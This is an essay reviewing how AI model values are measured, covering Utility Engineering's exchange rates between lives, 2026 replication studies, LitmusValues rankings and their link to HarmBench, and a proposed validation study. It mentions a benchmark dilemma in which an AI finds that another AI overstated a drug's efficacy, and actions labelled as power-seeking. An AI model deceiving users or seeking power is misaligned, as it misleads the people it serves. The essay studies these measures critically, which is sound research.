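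Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They gave a model each pair they used 20 times, ten times in each order. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted 92.0 per cent of its preferences on pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answers at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle.

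The choices of large models therefore follow an order, though many of the pairs are easy, since hardly anyone would prefer the asteroid. But the fit does not show what produces the order. The choices of a program that always picked the longer sentence would also fit an order perfectly, whichever option came first. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked models which of two US cities has more people. A single ordering was enough to describe the answers of Gemma 4 31B, and that ordering reflects the model's knowledge of cities, not a preference for large ones.

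Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, punctuation, question wording and option labels, and placed the questions inside long software logs. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities correlated strongly across versions. However, the researchers compared these correlations only with those for random utilities, which are easy to exceed because any two respondents would put the asteroid near the bottom. It would be better to compare them with correlations between different models' utilities, especially as the larger models' utilities resemble one another.

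Some answers depended on the order of the options. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first, but it changed its choice when the sum rose to $10,000 or fell to $1,000. The researchers interpret always answering "A" as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders improved the predictions for a wide range of models, which supports this interpretation.

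Other tests went beyond the original choices. Under utility theory, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth the average of the two outcomes' utilities. Larger models came closer to this, although better arithmetic could also explain the improvement. In answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows some agreement between the choices and the open answers, but a model gives up nothing by naming a painting.

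The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of simulated citizens. Its agreement with the citizens on new pairs rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, but the share of its open answers that matched its own utilities fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. The fine-tuning therefore mostly shows that training can change answers in the trained format.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

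The most widely discussed result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate this, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility curve for each country, *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives saved, and found the numbers of lives at which the two countries' utilities were equal.

Such a ratio can be large even when the preference is slight. Suppose *a* is 0.1 for both countries and *b* is 0.23 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then equals e^(0.23 / 0.1), or about ten American lives. If the square root in Thurstone's formula equals 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59 per cent of the time. It would also choose ten Japanese lives over one only 59 per cent of the time, so the ratio is large mainly because the number of lives barely affects the model's choices.

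Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ranking of countries disappears when the model can answer "no preference". Indifference alone cannot explain the forced ranking, because a truly indifferent model's answers should split evenly when averaged over both orders of the options. The model evidently has some tendency that breaks ties between nationalities. The forced ranking does not establish whether this tendency would affect any decision in which the model could treat people equally.

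The prompt also leaves out that the people in the other option die. When a critic reran the released code with that consequence spelled out, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. Mazeika replied that repeated runs give nearly identical exchange rates, which is evidence of reliability for one wording. He also said that the options were meant as news about the world, not as exclusive alternatives, and that letting models reason first brings the rates much closer to 1. These replies support the claim that models' quick answers follow a preference order, but they weaken the claim that the ratios measure how much a model values lives.

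### Tests of the claim in 2026

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models choose the worse of two moral violations. The violations covered seven concerns from moral foundations theory. Testing each model at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders gave 60 sets of choices. A single ranking of the concerns fitted 36 of the sets. In only 8 sets did the model follow its ranking at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair. Reversing the presentation order changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons.

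Averaging each model's 12 sets produced a coherent ranking for four of the five models, but it matched none of the individual sets. In one case, reversing the order of the options almost reversed Grok's ranking. An indifferent model that tends to pick the first option would do the same, so the result is compatible with how Mazeika and colleagues explain order effects. But it also means that a coherent average ranking can hide the absence of any stable one. The models answered without reasoning, so the finding applies only to immediate responses.

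Chawla and colleagues found a different kind of inconsistency in seven open models. If a language model usually chooses honesty over kindness and kindness over brevity, most simple models of noisy choice predict that it will choose honesty over brevity at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The seven models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and presentation order were held constant. This is evidence against treating all inconsistency as the same kind of noise around a single ranking. It does not refute the fit in *Utility Engineering*, because a Thurstone model with unequal variances can also break the rule.

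The paper's explanation is that a language model switches between several coherent orderings. The statistical model of this switching often predicted new choices better, but it fitted a single ordering in 8 of 28 combinations of language model and task. It also fitted nearly five orderings to one language model's answers about city populations, which don't involve values. Finding several orderings is therefore not good evidence that a language model has several sets of values.

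*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the most direct test of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman first replicated the basic result in seven newer models, where fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese. In the prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low.

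| What differed between two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% |

The interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any average effect of the preferred outcomes on quality was small. The other rows show that the models could have written better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. But all the judges were language models, and part of the appeal's effect may be that it produced longer texts. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor, although the harmful outcomes did change their work.

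Zhou and Ackerman's result contradicts the claim that these utilities motivate effort, but it leaves open whether they influence advice or choices between actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to elicited choices to predict the last round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the money a model won for itself.

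### LitmusValues

Chiu and colleagues took their 16 values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded 1,040 short questions into more than 10,000 dilemmas, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of them. The method follows that of DailyDilemmas, an earlier collection of everyday human dilemmas by Chiu and two colleagues. In one of the AI dilemmas, an AI finds that another AI has overstated how well a drug works, but exposing the overstatement would deprive dying children of treatment.

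Claude also labelled the values behind each action. If a model exposes the deception, the choice counts as a win for truthfulness over protection and collaboration. Two people checked the labels for 150 dilemmas and rated them 4.25 out of 5 on average for how well the value supported the action. But an action can carry several values, and Elo ratings don't show which of them influenced the choice. If respect often accompanies privacy, respect will gain points from choices that privacy alone explains.

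The rankings were fairly consistent across five settings, such as healthcare and education, in the two models tested for consistency. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored .76 and GPT-4o .69. When the researchers asked the same models directly which of two values mattered more, the resulting rankings correlated with those from the dilemmas at −.32 and −.12. Privacy ranked fourteenth for both models when they were asked directly and first in the dilemmas. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, but there is no sign that the two methods agree.

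Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated the comparison on 24 models and added "equal preference" and "depends" as possible answers. When only the direct questions offered these answers, their agreement with the dilemmas rose in many models, for example from about .2 to .7 in Llama 3.1 405B. When the dilemmas offered them too, agreement fell to around zero or below in many models.

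Models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 per cent of the direct questions, and the researchers had to leave these answers out of the rankings. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model is neutral on 90 per cent of them, only 12 pairs remain, and each value appears in 1.5 of those on average. The lower correlations may therefore reflect a lack of usable answers more than a conflict between stated values and choices. Putting a model's stated ranking into its system prompt did not reliably make its choices match that ranking, and it reduced agreement in the Claude models.

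Chiu and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for the claim about risk. The first is that actions labelled truthful were 78 per cent less likely than others to involve power-seeking, while actions labelled creative were 2.9 times as likely to. Claude supplied both the value labels and the risk labels, so the pattern partly reflects how Claude labels actions, and a program that chose by tossing a coin would show a similar one.

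The second kind is more independent. Chiu and colleagues correlated the rating of each value across 28 models with scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models resist requests for help with harms such as cybercrime. Safer models gave more weight to privacy (.51), truthfulness (.43) and respect (.40), and less to care (−.48), learning (−.49) and sustainability (−.55). The other 10 correlations were not significant, and only sustainability would remain significant after a standard correction for 16 tests. Several of the models are different sizes of the same model, and the researchers did not control for general ability in this analysis.

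### Why some values must lose

The negative result for care has another possible cause. Ranks always add up to the same total, so, like forced choices among a fixed set of values, they produce negative correlations between the values. If *k* values vary equally, the correlations average −1 / (*k* − 1), or −.07 for 16 values. The fixed total also means that the values' covariances with any outside score must add up to zero. If privacy is positively associated with safety, for example, the other values must on balance be negatively associated with it. Elo ratings also have a fixed total, because one value gains what another loses.

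In this invented example, three models give care exactly the same weight:

| Model | Weight of privacy | Weight of care | Weight of learning | Resulting order | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 | Care, learning, privacy | 60 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 | Care, privacy, learning | 70 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 2 | Privacy, care, learning | 80 |

If first place earns three points, second place two and third place one, care gets 3, 3 and 2 points across the models. These points correlate at −.87 with safety, even though the models do not differ in care. To find out whether care itself predicts harm, a researcher needs a measure on which care can rise without another value falling, such as how much a model will give up to help someone.

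### Results of the audit

| Step | *Utility Engineering* | LitmusValues |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Partly shown: choices are ordered, but a guiding value system is a larger claim | Partly shown: some ratings go with a safety score |
| Respondents | Partly shown: 23 models, many from the same families | Partly shown: 28 models, some closely related |
| Form checks | Partly shown: stable in two models, but a neutral option removes the ranking of countries | Partly shown: stable across settings, but not with neutral options |
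| Second method | Partly shown: open answers often match in the largest models | Contradicted in two models, and dependent on the answer options |
| Ability controls | Not tested: coherence correlates at .76 with MMLU scores | Not tested for the link with HarmBench |
| Predicted relations | Partly shown: larger models value gambles more consistently | Not tested independently of Claude's labels |
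| Behaviour | Contradicted for effort on writing tasks | Partly shown: six of 16 values, before correction |

The same steps give these results for five measures from earlier sections. "Not tested" means that none of the studies described in those sections included the check.

| Measure | Claim | Respondents | Form checks | Second method | Ability controls | Predicted relations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
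| ETHICS | Moral knowledge: partly shown, labels disputed | Shown: many models | Not tested | Not tested | Contradicted: tracks ability | Not tested | Not tested |
| MFQ | Weight of five foundations: partly shown | Partly shown: often repeats or personas | Contradicted: reversed options change answers | Not tested across models | Not tested | Partly shown: one of two clusters | Contradicted, but imprecisely |
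| PVQ | Order of ten values: partly shown | Partly shown: often repeats or personas | Partly shown: versions agree, topics shift scores | Partly shown: .31 with replies | Not tested | Partly shown: circle appears with personas | Partly shown: .32 with chosen actions |
| MoralChoice | Moral beliefs: partly shown | Shown: 28 models | Partly shown: some models inconsistent | Not tested | Contradicted: tracks ability | Not tested | Not tested |
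| VALACT-15K | Enacted values: partly shown | Partly shown: ten models | Partly shown: five prompts | Partly shown: .32 with PVQ | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested: written options only |

### A validation study for about $9,000

A small team could fill most of these gaps for a new test of care, honesty and respect for authority. The team would need about 40 models from at least 12 families. With 40 independent models, a correlation of .50 would have a 95 per cent interval from about .22 to .70, and a correlation below about .31 would not differ significantly from zero. The intervals would be wider if some of the models were related.

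For each value, the team writes 30 rating items and 30 forced choices. The ratings come in four forms, with two wordings and two scale directions. The forced choices come in eight forms, which vary the order of the options, whether the question is about which consideration matters more or which matters less, and whether there is a neutral answer. Each forced choice sets a value against an external drawback. Every model answers each form three times, along with 360 questions on general ability and value-free ratings.

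The models also write replies to 20 requests for advice and 20 tasks per value, twice each. In the tasks, acting on the value makes it harder to do what the user asked. Three people rate 60 of each model's replies without knowing which model wrote them, and a language model scores all of them. The prices below are assumptions:

| Part | Amount | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking items | 80 hours | $40 an hour | $3,200 |
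| Short answers | 144,000 | $0.002 each | $288 |
| Written replies | 9,600 | $0.02 each | $192 |
| Scores from a model judge | 9,600 | $0.01 each | $96 |
| Human ratings, 90 seconds each | 7,200 | $20 an hour | $3,600 |
| Reserve of 20 per cent | | | $1,475 |
| Total | | | $8,851 |

If long reasoning made the models ten times as expensive to run, their part of the budget would rise from $576 to $5,760. Human ratings cost the most, but only they can reveal a bias that the judge shares with the models. A pilot with ten models would show whether the raters agree well enough and whether 60 replies per model are enough.

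The team should decide before the main study which results would stop it from publishing a claim about the models' values. These thresholds are judgement calls, and a riskier use would justify stricter ones:

| Result | What the team could still report |
|---|---|
| Model rankings from two halves of the question forms correlate below .70 | Answers to particular forms |
| Models choose the neutral answer in more than half of the comparisons | How often they decline to rank the values |
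| Agreement on the same value across methods does not clearly exceed agreement between different values within a method | Scores for each format, without the name of a value |
| The agreement disappears after controlling for ability or answering habits | A score that may reflect those causes |
| Scores do not predict behaviour in the costly tasks | "Stated care", if the other checks succeed |
| People and the model judge rank the models differently | The human ratings only |
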